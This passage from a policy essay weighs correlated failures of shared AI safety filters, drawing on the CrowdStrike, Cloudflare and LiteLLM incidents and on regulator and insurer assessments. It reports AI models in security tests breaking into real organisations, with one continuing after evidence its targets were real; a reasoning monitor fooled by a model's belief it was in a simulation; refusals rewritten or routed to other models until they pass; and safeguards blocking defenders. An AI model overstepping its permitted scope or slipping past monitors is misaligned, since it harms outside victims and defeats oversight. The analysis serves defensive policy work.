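CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install on their computers. Its sensor watches each machine for attacks, using detection files that CrowdStrike sends regularly. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a file for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Machines that loaded the file crashed, restarted and crashed again.

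CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20, and the company's checks missed the difference before release. The Hacker News (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several shortcomings behind the crash.

Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The failure still caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations. The failure of a small share of machines can do great damage if hospitals and airlines depend on them, so there is less reason to take comfort, as Schneier did to some extent, from how few vulnerable computers the Storm worm reached.

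Machines running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so an airline with a mix of operating systems would have kept some of its computers running. Staying on an older version of the sensor probably offered much less protection, since CrowdStrike issued its fix for every Windows version of the sensor from 7.11 onwards, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

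CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected any machine that hadn't yet loaded it. But a computer that keeps crashing can't reliably download a correction, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

In the terms used for AI filters, this was an outage caused by a bad update. A hosted filter would probably recover faster, because nobody would have to visit each customer's machines.

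### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks on the way. One of its products, Bot Management, works a lot like an AI filter. Its customers share a machine-learning model that gives every request a score, which helps to show whether the request came from a person or a program. Each customer sets its own threshold for blocking requests.

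Cloudflare's bot-detection model depends on a file listing its features, the traits it uses to judge a request. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new bots. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The model normally uses about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare (2025) gives two start times for the trouble, 11:20 and 11:28.

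The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles the traffic, a customer was using. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version produced no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on that version with rules to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors, while those whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

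The same bad file caused an outage for some customers, many false blocks for others, and no trouble for the rest. Differences in version and settings can greatly change how a bad update affects customers, though they do little to stop a bypass of a shared classifier.

Cloudflare's email security service lost access to one of its sources of information about senders and became less accurate at detecting spam. Mail kept flowing, and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. If this had been the only symptom, people might have taken much longer to notice it.

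An automated test detected the main failure at 11:31, but the cause was hard to find. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence. They were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30, which ended the main outage after about three hours. Some services took until 17:06 to recover.

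Customers could do little during the outage because most couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel, whose login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Some may have routed their traffic around Cloudflare, which would have left them without its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for customers, including who had approved any emergency changes and whether there was a plan to undo them. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, noted that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

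### Four AI developers and one testing company

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came first, on 30 July. OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August, Meta in the same week, and Google on 18 September.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all used Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models. Each model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI told their models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In several cases the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model attacked the real one. An Irregular spokesperson called the cases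 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later confirmed that Google's case had the same cause (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

The number of victims is uncertain. Anthropic's first three incidents affected three organisations, and Google's also affected three, but most victims are unnamed, so the developers' counts may overlap. Meta's incident was in early July, and Anthropic later found a fourth of its own from January, so *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) is wrong to date all the incidents to May. The problem therefore went unnoticed for about six months.

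The four companies shared a supplier and a mistake in its setup. No default AI filter failed, and developers often switch off their usual safeguards for these tests to find out what a model can do without them. Irregular's chief executive blamed time pressure and said that nobody had configured the isolation controls, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side may have relied on the other to check. In the scheme that Schneider's workshop used for the Air Force, this was a configuration failure, which a uniform setup prevents only if whoever prepares it does so correctly.

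Having a common supplier also helped. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July told Irregular, which notified OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used its own testing company, Anthropic's discovery would have been much less useful to the others.

The models behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, while Google's model stopped. An internal Anthropic model also stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of that test. The same failure in a shared component can therefore cause more or less harm depending on the model behind it.

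Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the first three incidents, and found that the cyberattack classifiers in one of its released models would have blocked all three. However, a safeguard that relies on the model's own account of events can easily repeat the model's mistakes. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true.

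Two similar incidents that summer had other causes. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a sealed test environment. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Counting these with the Irregular cases would exaggerate how much damage the shared supplier did.

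### A malicious update to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is free software that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it containing code that stole passwords and access keys. They had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran whenever they built a new version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and that the scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

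LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the first bad version was released at 10:39 UTC and that both bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. The security company Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first release. The longer estimate seems more likely, because Integrity360's timeline has FutureSearch discovering the problem at 11:48, 69 minutes after that release. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) states that FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI, the site that distributes the software.

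The difference matters because LiteLLM is downloaded so often. It had 95 million downloads in the previous month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). At that average rate, it would be downloaded about 88,000 times in 40 minutes and nearly 400,000 times in three hours. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because one organisation may download the software many times a day and many downloads are of older versions.

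A default in the installation program, rather than in an AI filter, contributed to the incident: the program installed the newest version of LiteLLM unless the user named another. Organisations that had fixed the version in advance were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official packaged image, which fixes it for them. Some organisations that had not chosen LiteLLM were exposed because other software they used installed it automatically.

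The failure was a theft, which doesn't fit any of the three kinds of filter failure, but it spread the same way a bad update does. It was discovered by luck, when a mistake in the malicious code made copies of the code multiply until FutureSearch's system crashed. Without that mistake, the code might have kept stealing keys for much longer.

### Safeguards that blocked defenders

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that the team could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

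Of the AI cases in 2026, these false blocks come closest to the failure of a shared default. A provider's ordinary customers all face much the same safeguards, so a second company under attack that day would probably have had the same trouble. It isn't clear how much of the blocking was due to separate filters and how much to the models' own training, or how many providers were involved. Hugging Face refers to "providers", but TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) names two models, both Anthropic's.

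The same article has better evidence on whether different vendors' safeguards block the same things. Staff at ExtraHop, a security company, asked AI agents to investigate whether anyone was exploiting a known Windows flaw. Many models refused. Most completed the task after the staff reworded it, but one major model refused every version. The safeguards partly overlapped, but ExtraHop gave no counts from which to calculate a correlation.

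Security companies have responded by using several models. A coalition of 15 of them has proposed a design that makes it easy to switch to another model when the first refuses. This diversity benefits defenders, who need only one model that will help, but it also benefits attackers who need only one success. A product that automatically passes each refused request to another model is in effect only as strict as its most permissive model.

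### No public case of a mass bypass

There appears to be no public record of attackers using one bypass of a default AI filter against many organisations. Unit 42 found a prompt that got past three cloud platforms' input filters, but this was a researcher's test.

One possible explanation for the lack of past cases is that attackers rarely try to bypass many organisations' filters. Someone who wants harmful instructions can use a model with public weights and no filter, so they have little reason to try the chatbots of a bank, a hospital and a school in turn. Attackers have more to gain when the systems behind the filters can move money or release private records. As companies give agents more of these powers, the lack of past cases will become less reassuring.

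Some cases would probably also never become public. A request that the classifier misses raises no alarm, so an organisation may never find it. If it does, it sees one bad answer from its own chatbot and may not know that the vendor's other customers have received the same request. The vendor is best placed to see the pattern, but it can correct the classifier without telling anyone, and publishing the details would draw attention to a weakness.

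The Irregular incidents show how easily this could happen. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had complete records of what its models did, yet its first search of about 141,000 test runs missed one of the four incidents. The developers then disclosed their cases separately over seven weeks, and only Irregular's statements confirmed that the cases had a common cause. In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected.

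To establish that a mass bypass had happened, investigators would need records from several organisations showing that the same input, or type of input, had passed the same filter. Most organisations would have to keep those records and be willing to share them.

### How fast harm and repair travel

| Incident | Time until somebody noticed | Time until central repair | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
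| CrowdStrike | Crashes were obvious at once | 78 minutes | Repairing machines, which took about ten days |
| Cloudflare | Minutes | About 3 hours | Restarting some services, which took under 3 more hours |
| LiteLLM | About 70 minutes | Probably about 3 hours | Replacing every stolen password and key |
| Irregular's tests | About 6 months | The same day, according to its chief executive | Finding and helping the organisations that the models had broken into |
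| Blocked security work | At once | None reported | Switching to other models |

Central repair was usually quick once somebody understood the problem. The delays came in noticing and diagnosing the problem, and later in undoing damage that the vendor couldn't reach. The vendor of an AI filter would probably find and repair an over-strict update about as quickly as Cloudflare found and repaired its fault, but a bypass could last as long as the open connection in Irregular's tests.

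This affects whether quick repairs can deter an attacker. In the earlier example, a bypass cost $50,000 to find and earned $1,000 from each organisation. If a script can attack one organisation a minute, the attacker breaks even after 50 minutes. If the vendor took three hours to respond, as Cloudflare did, the attacker would make a profit of $130,000. If nobody noticed the attack, the script would get through all 1,000 organisations in under 17 hours.

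### Staged release, rollback and fallback

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a few customers, watches for trouble, and then sends it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to a random 1% of the machines it crashed and then stopped, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A staged release would also limit the damage from a mistake in a company's own settings, such as the malformed identifier that can stop all of an organisation's Bedrock calls.

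A staged rollout has to cover everything that changes. Cloudflare was introducing new database permissions gradually, but the file the database produced went to the whole network within minutes. The partly completed permissions change also made the fault harder to diagnose.

Releasing security updates in stages delays protection as well as mistakes. Cloudflare sends out its bot file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. If an AI filter vendor has a correction for a bypass that criminals are already using, sending it to 1% of customers first leaves the other 99% exposed. It may be sensible to release urgent corrections quickly and routine updates slowly, if the vendor can tell them apart.

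Monitoring the first customers to receive an update works well for finding crashes and false blocks, which people report, but badly for finding new blind spots. If an update makes a classifier miss a type of harmful request that it used to catch, those customers will see fewer blocks and may consider that an improvement. To detect the problem, the vendor would need to test the new version on a collection of known harmful requests before each stage of the rollout.

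Customers can stage updates themselves by waiting before they install them. Dholakia and Jaff plan to do this for the software that LiteLLM depends on. Waiting one day would have protected users from both malicious versions, since PyPI removed them within hours. But if every organisation waited a day and nobody tested the software in the meantime, they would all install the malicious version a day later. Customers of a hosted AI filter generally can't delay updates.

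Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. It ended the main part of Cloudflare's outage, and it should also suit hosted AI filters, because in both cases the vendor controls the servers. A vendor has to keep the old classifier ready to run and know which change to reverse. Rollback can't retrieve a stolen key or a harmful answer a chatbot has already given.

A fallback mode is what a system does when a component stops working. For an AI filter, it could mean sending requests to a second vendor's filter, handing them to a person, or turning off an agent's ability to make payments while leaving the chatbot running. During its outage, Cloudflare moved two internal services to an older version of its proxy at 13:05. That version had the same fault, but the fault did less harm there.

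A fallback must not depend on the component that failed. A bank that planned to switch off Cloudflare's bot rules in an emergency would have needed the control panel, which most customers couldn't open. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and test, before an incident happens, a model that can run on their own computers.

The system also has to detect when the fallback is needed. Suppose a bank's software switches to a second filter whenever the first returns an error. A failure like the one on Cloudflare's newer proxy would trigger the switch, but one like the older proxy's wouldn't, because that proxy returned a score of zero, which looks like a valid answer. An alarm for sharp changes in the share of blocked requests would catch the second type of failure. It could also catch a filter that stops blocking anything, though not one that misses a single rare type of request.

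| Incident | Would a staged release have limited it? | Would a rollback? | Would a fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Yes, greatly | Only for machines that hadn't crashed | Yes, for organisations with spare machines on another operating system |
| Cloudflare | Yes, if it had covered the bot file | Yes, and sooner if engineers had found the cause earlier | Partly, as it did for two internal services |
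| LiteLLM | Yes, for users who waited | It stopped new thefts but couldn't recover stolen keys | No |
| Irregular's tests | Only if somebody had checked the first tests for internet traffic | No, because no earlier correct setup is known | No, because nothing appeared to have failed |
| Blocked security work | Probably not, because the safeguards were working as designed | No | Yes, and it did |

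## How public bodies and insurers assess the risk

Regulators and insurers have to write rules and set prices before anyone has measured how often AI filters fail together, so much of what they have published is expert judgement. They also focus on shared AI models and cloud services and say little about filters, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell all three.

### The International AI Safety Report

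The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is probably the assessment with the broadest official backing. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It summarises existing research and doesn't recommend policies.

Bengio and colleagues list reliance on a few models as one of ten challenges that make AI risks hard to manage. A few models, mostly from the US and China, support applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

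The passage cites seven works, but much of their support is indirect. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof concerns firms competing for the same job candidates, and it doesn't require any sudden failure. Bommasani and colleagues measured shared failures, but in models that made predictions about people or photographs, and sharing a base model had mixed effects. The other works include a philosophical article on arbitrary decisions by algorithms and a taxonomy of systemic risks. To support the claim that separately built models are similar, the passage relies on a hypothesis about how models represent information and a survey of related research. But two models could represent a sentence similarly and still differ in whether they block it. Kim and colleagues' counts of shared wrong answers would have been more direct evidence, but the passage doesn't cite them.

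The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

The second edition also describes defence-in-depth, a broader form of layering that can include controls outside the AI system, such as limits on access to laboratory materials. Bengio and colleagues compare it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, but add that it may be less effective against systemic risks than against accidents and misuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that layers can also protect less in combination than their separate results suggest.

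### The Bank of England and critical suppliers

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole British financial system. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the committee has monitored banks' dependence on outside suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few of them could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers directly.

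The committee has since applied the same reasoning to AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that advances in AI are connecting financial institutions more closely through shared technologies and providers. The committee also considered what might happen if AI agents at different institutions responded to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

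These are judgements about where the danger lies and whether it is growing or shrinking. The Bank also has some measurements of AI use. In a survey published in November 2024, about three quarters of financial firms already used AI, and foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots, accounted for about a sixth of the uses. Those figures don't measure how many banks would let the same harmful request through.

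The committee's 2021 warning led to a law that lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" and put it under the direct oversight of financial regulators. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added five suppliers of financial data, software and payment services in November, bringing the total to nine. The list includes three major vendors of AI filters, but the government chose them as cloud providers. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

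Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The oversight covers only services that the financial system depends on. The Treasury tells each company which of its services are "material", and those face stricter rules, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The government's announcements don't mention AI filters.

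In a letter in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the minister Rachel Blake wrote that designation as a critical third party implies no judgement about a service's quality, security or reliability. A bank therefore can't treat Microsoft's designation as evidence that Microsoft's filter works well, and the bank remains responsible for managing the risks from its suppliers.

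### Why resilience rules may miss a bypass

British financial firms have to decide how much disruption to each important service they could tolerate, often expressed as a length of time, and show that they could stay within that limit. Regulators developed these rules with outages in mind. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that this approach misses AI systems that keep running while their answers get worse. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might score every applicant on time but become less accurate as the bank attracts different customers. Because there would be no outage, the bank would not breach a limit based on time.

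Shelby's argument applies even more clearly to a filter with a blind spot, which returns its results on time but gets some of them wrong. If the blind spot was there from the first day, even a monitor for declining accuracy would not detect it. Resilience rules can therefore help with outages and with updates that cause obvious trouble, but they probably help much less with bypasses.

### Do European or American rules reach filter settings?

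The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to the financial sector since January 2025. An AI system that supports a financial service counts as ordinary information technology under DORA, so the rules on testing, incident reporting and suppliers apply to it. EU regulators can now directly supervise 19 technology companies that they named as critical in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on this supervision.

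The EU's AI Act reserves its category of systemic risk for the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this could overlook smaller systems that critical infrastructure depends on. A filter's classifier may well be such a system, since it can be far smaller than the model it guards. Hacker and colleagues would treat the failure of one widely used model as a systemic risk, along with simultaneous failures of several models trained on similar data. These categories would cover both a shared filter and separately built filters with the same blind spots, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely either failure is.

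In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile that recommends ways to manage the technology's risks. The profile is voluntary, so it doesn't require organisations to change suppliers or turn on a filter.

Shelby's comparison of these rules does not suggest that any of them sets a filter's threshold or stops organisations from sharing a classifier. A supervisor might still examine a bank's filter while reviewing its testing or documentation. The private standard AIUC-1 comes closer to regulating filters. It calls for specific safeguards against invented answers, including filters that check whether an answer's sources support it, and a company has to pass outside tests to get certified.

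### How insurers think about many claims from one cause

Simultaneous failures matter financially to insurers because one cause can lead to claims from many customers, a danger they call "accumulation". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines how this applies to AI agents. Many of the contributors work in insurance, and three, including Trout, work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. They have relevant expertise, but also an interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

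Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies for up to $10 million each. A fire at one company's office can cost the insurer at most $10 million. If 400 of the companies use AI from three providers, split equally, a serious failure at one provider could lead to claims from about 133 companies, or up to $1.33 billion.

Insurers currently limit this danger by excluding some shared causes, such as a large outage at a model provider, and by capping payouts at tens of millions of dollars per policy. An exclusion does not prevent the failure, and the 133 companies would bear the excluded loss themselves. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer may have accepted this risk without noticing or charging for it.

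A court ruling can also cause accumulation. Suppose a judge ruled that a company had failed to take reasonable care because it kept its vendor's default filter. Every other customer that kept the default might become easier to sue on the same day, even though no filter had changed. Using filters that fail on different inputs wouldn't remove this risk if all the customers had kept their defaults.

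Trout and colleagues, citing other sources, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud services behind AI agents. But they say nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on the same three model providers or the same few cloud companies. Their percentages are therefore better used as rough guides than for pricing insurance.

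A combined share also leaves out how the market divides among the three companies. If they split 80% of deployments equally, two deployments picked at random have about a 21% chance of using the same one of the three. If one company has 60% and the other two have 10% each, the chance is 38%.

Neither share measures how widely each filter is used. An OpenAI model can run behind Microsoft's filter at one company and Amazon's at another, so model shares could make filter use look more or less concentrated than it is.

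### Does a backup model bring a different filter?

Trout and colleagues argue that a failure at one model provider might do less harm than the provider's market share suggests, because each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways and most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready to take over. They cite no evidence for either claim. Even if most developers do have a backup, they may still be using the same filter after they switch.

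| Main model | Backup model | What happens to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Any model behind Redpanda's gateway | Another model behind the same gateway | Amazon's filter still checks everything |
| A model on Microsoft Foundry with the default filter | Another model on Foundry with the default filter | Microsoft's filter still checks everything |
| A model on Foundry with the default filter | Gemini 2.5 or later with Google's default settings | Microsoft's filter goes, and no adjustable filter replaces it |
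| A model on Foundry with the default filter | A model on Bedrock with a guardrail the customer created | Amazon's filter replaces Microsoft's |

In the first two arrangements, the backup helps if the main model stops working but not if the filter fails. The third could be worse than a stoppage, because the chatbot would keep answering during an outage and the staff running it might not realise they had lost a filter until somebody noticed a harmful answer.

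Only the last arrangement gives the organisation a second vendor's classifiers, and even then a bypass usually wouldn't trigger the switch to them, because it causes no error. The organisation would have to run both filters at the same time to be protected by both.

### Five policy options

The table compares five ways that governments, regulators or insurers could respond. Its answers are inferences from evidence about other systems, since there seem to be no trials of these policies on AI filters.

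| Option | Who would bear most of the cost | Would it make failures less correlated? | Would it reduce the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of shared components | Vendors and resellers | Only if customers respond by changing filters | Yes, if it helps others prepare |
| Sector-wide test of one failure | The firms and suppliers that take part | Not by itself | Yes, if they fix what they find |
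| Incident reporting | The organisations that report | No | Yes, by speeding up repairs |
| Minimum default settings | Vendors, and users whose legitimate requests the filters block | No, and they could make it worse | Yes, by preventing some failures |
| Limits on concentration | Customers who have to switch, and large vendors | Yes, if the filters fail on different inputs | Yes, when one failure would hit many organisations |

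Disclosure is probably the cheapest option. A reseller such as Redpanda would have to identify whose classifier it uses, which would let a hospital discover that two filters it thought were different were the same. Regulators could also count how many hospitals depended on each classifier. A public list might help attackers choose the filter with the most customers, so vendors could give customer counts to regulators and insurers in confidence.

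In a sector-wide test, many organisations would respond to the same imagined failure. Trout and colleagues want the Bank of England and others to develop such scenarios for AI, with estimates of the losses, and note that Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for something similar. A scenario limited to an outage would not reveal the filters' blind spots. Regulators could also send one confidential set of harmful requests to the filters of every large bank and count how many filters each request got past. They could then measure how correlated the filters' failures are instead of relying on judgement.

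British regulators generally recover their costs through fees, and in November 2026 they began asking how to charge for overseeing critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers would probably pass some of the cost on to the banks, and the banks to their customers. A fee that rose faster than a supplier's income from the financial sector would resemble the charge on reliance that Nagaraj and Lee proposed, but the regulators want to recover their costs rather than discourage banks from using large suppliers.

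Incident reporting could be especially valuable when many organisations share a filter, because one report can lead to a repair for all of them. In the earlier example, an attacker had to use a bypass on 50 organisations to recover the $50,000 it cost to find. If each victim independently had only a 2% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of the first 50 would notice would be about 64%. At 10% each, it would be over 99%. Whoever noticed would also have to report it quickly, and the vendor would have to act before the attacker moved on.

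Trout and colleagues doubt that companies will voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and point to evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information from people who might sue. They recommend mandatory reporting of severe incidents, alongside a voluntary, anonymous database. The AI Act already requires some reports, but much of the information will reach only regulators. A provisional deal in May 2026 also postponed the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

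A minimum default might require every vendor to give new customers a working filter set to medium strength. Microsoft's experience with sign-in settings suggests that many organisations would keep that setting. The filter would also wrongly block some legitimate uses by people such as nurses and police officers.

Limits on concentration are the only option aimed directly at correlated failures, and also the most intrusive. The British regime supervises large suppliers rather than capping their market share. A cap would force some organisations to replace the filter they prefer, perhaps with a weaker one, and would achieve little if the new filter failed on the same inputs.

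### One baseline or many filters?

Requiring everyone to meet a baseline can conflict with diversity, but only if the baseline replaces filters that already work.

Suppose 50 organisations use the same filter, which misses 5% of harmful requests, and another 50 have no filter. A harmful request sent to all 100 always gets through at the 50 without a filter, and 5% of the time it gets through at all 100. If a regulator makes everyone use the filter, the request still gets through at all 100 organisations 5% of the time, but otherwise it gets through at none. More organisations now share a filter, but none is worse protected than before.

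If the second group already had a different filter that also missed 5%, independently of the first, only one request in 400 would get past all 100 organisations. Moving everyone to the first filter would raise this to one in 20, while the average number of failures would stay the same.

A regulator could avoid much of this conflict by requiring a specific result instead of a specific product. Trout and colleagues favour such standards, which they compare to measuring a car's braking distance rather than checking that it has brakes. A rule might require a filter to block at least 95% of a set of harmful requests and no more than 1% of legitimate ones. Microsoft, Google and a small newcomer could meet it with different classifiers.

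The test could still make filters more alike. If the regulator published the test requests, vendors would train on them and might all neglect whatever the test left out. Keeping the requests secret and replacing them regularly would help. The regulator could also publish how many requests both filters in each pair missed, so that a hospital choosing a second filter could see which would add the most protection.
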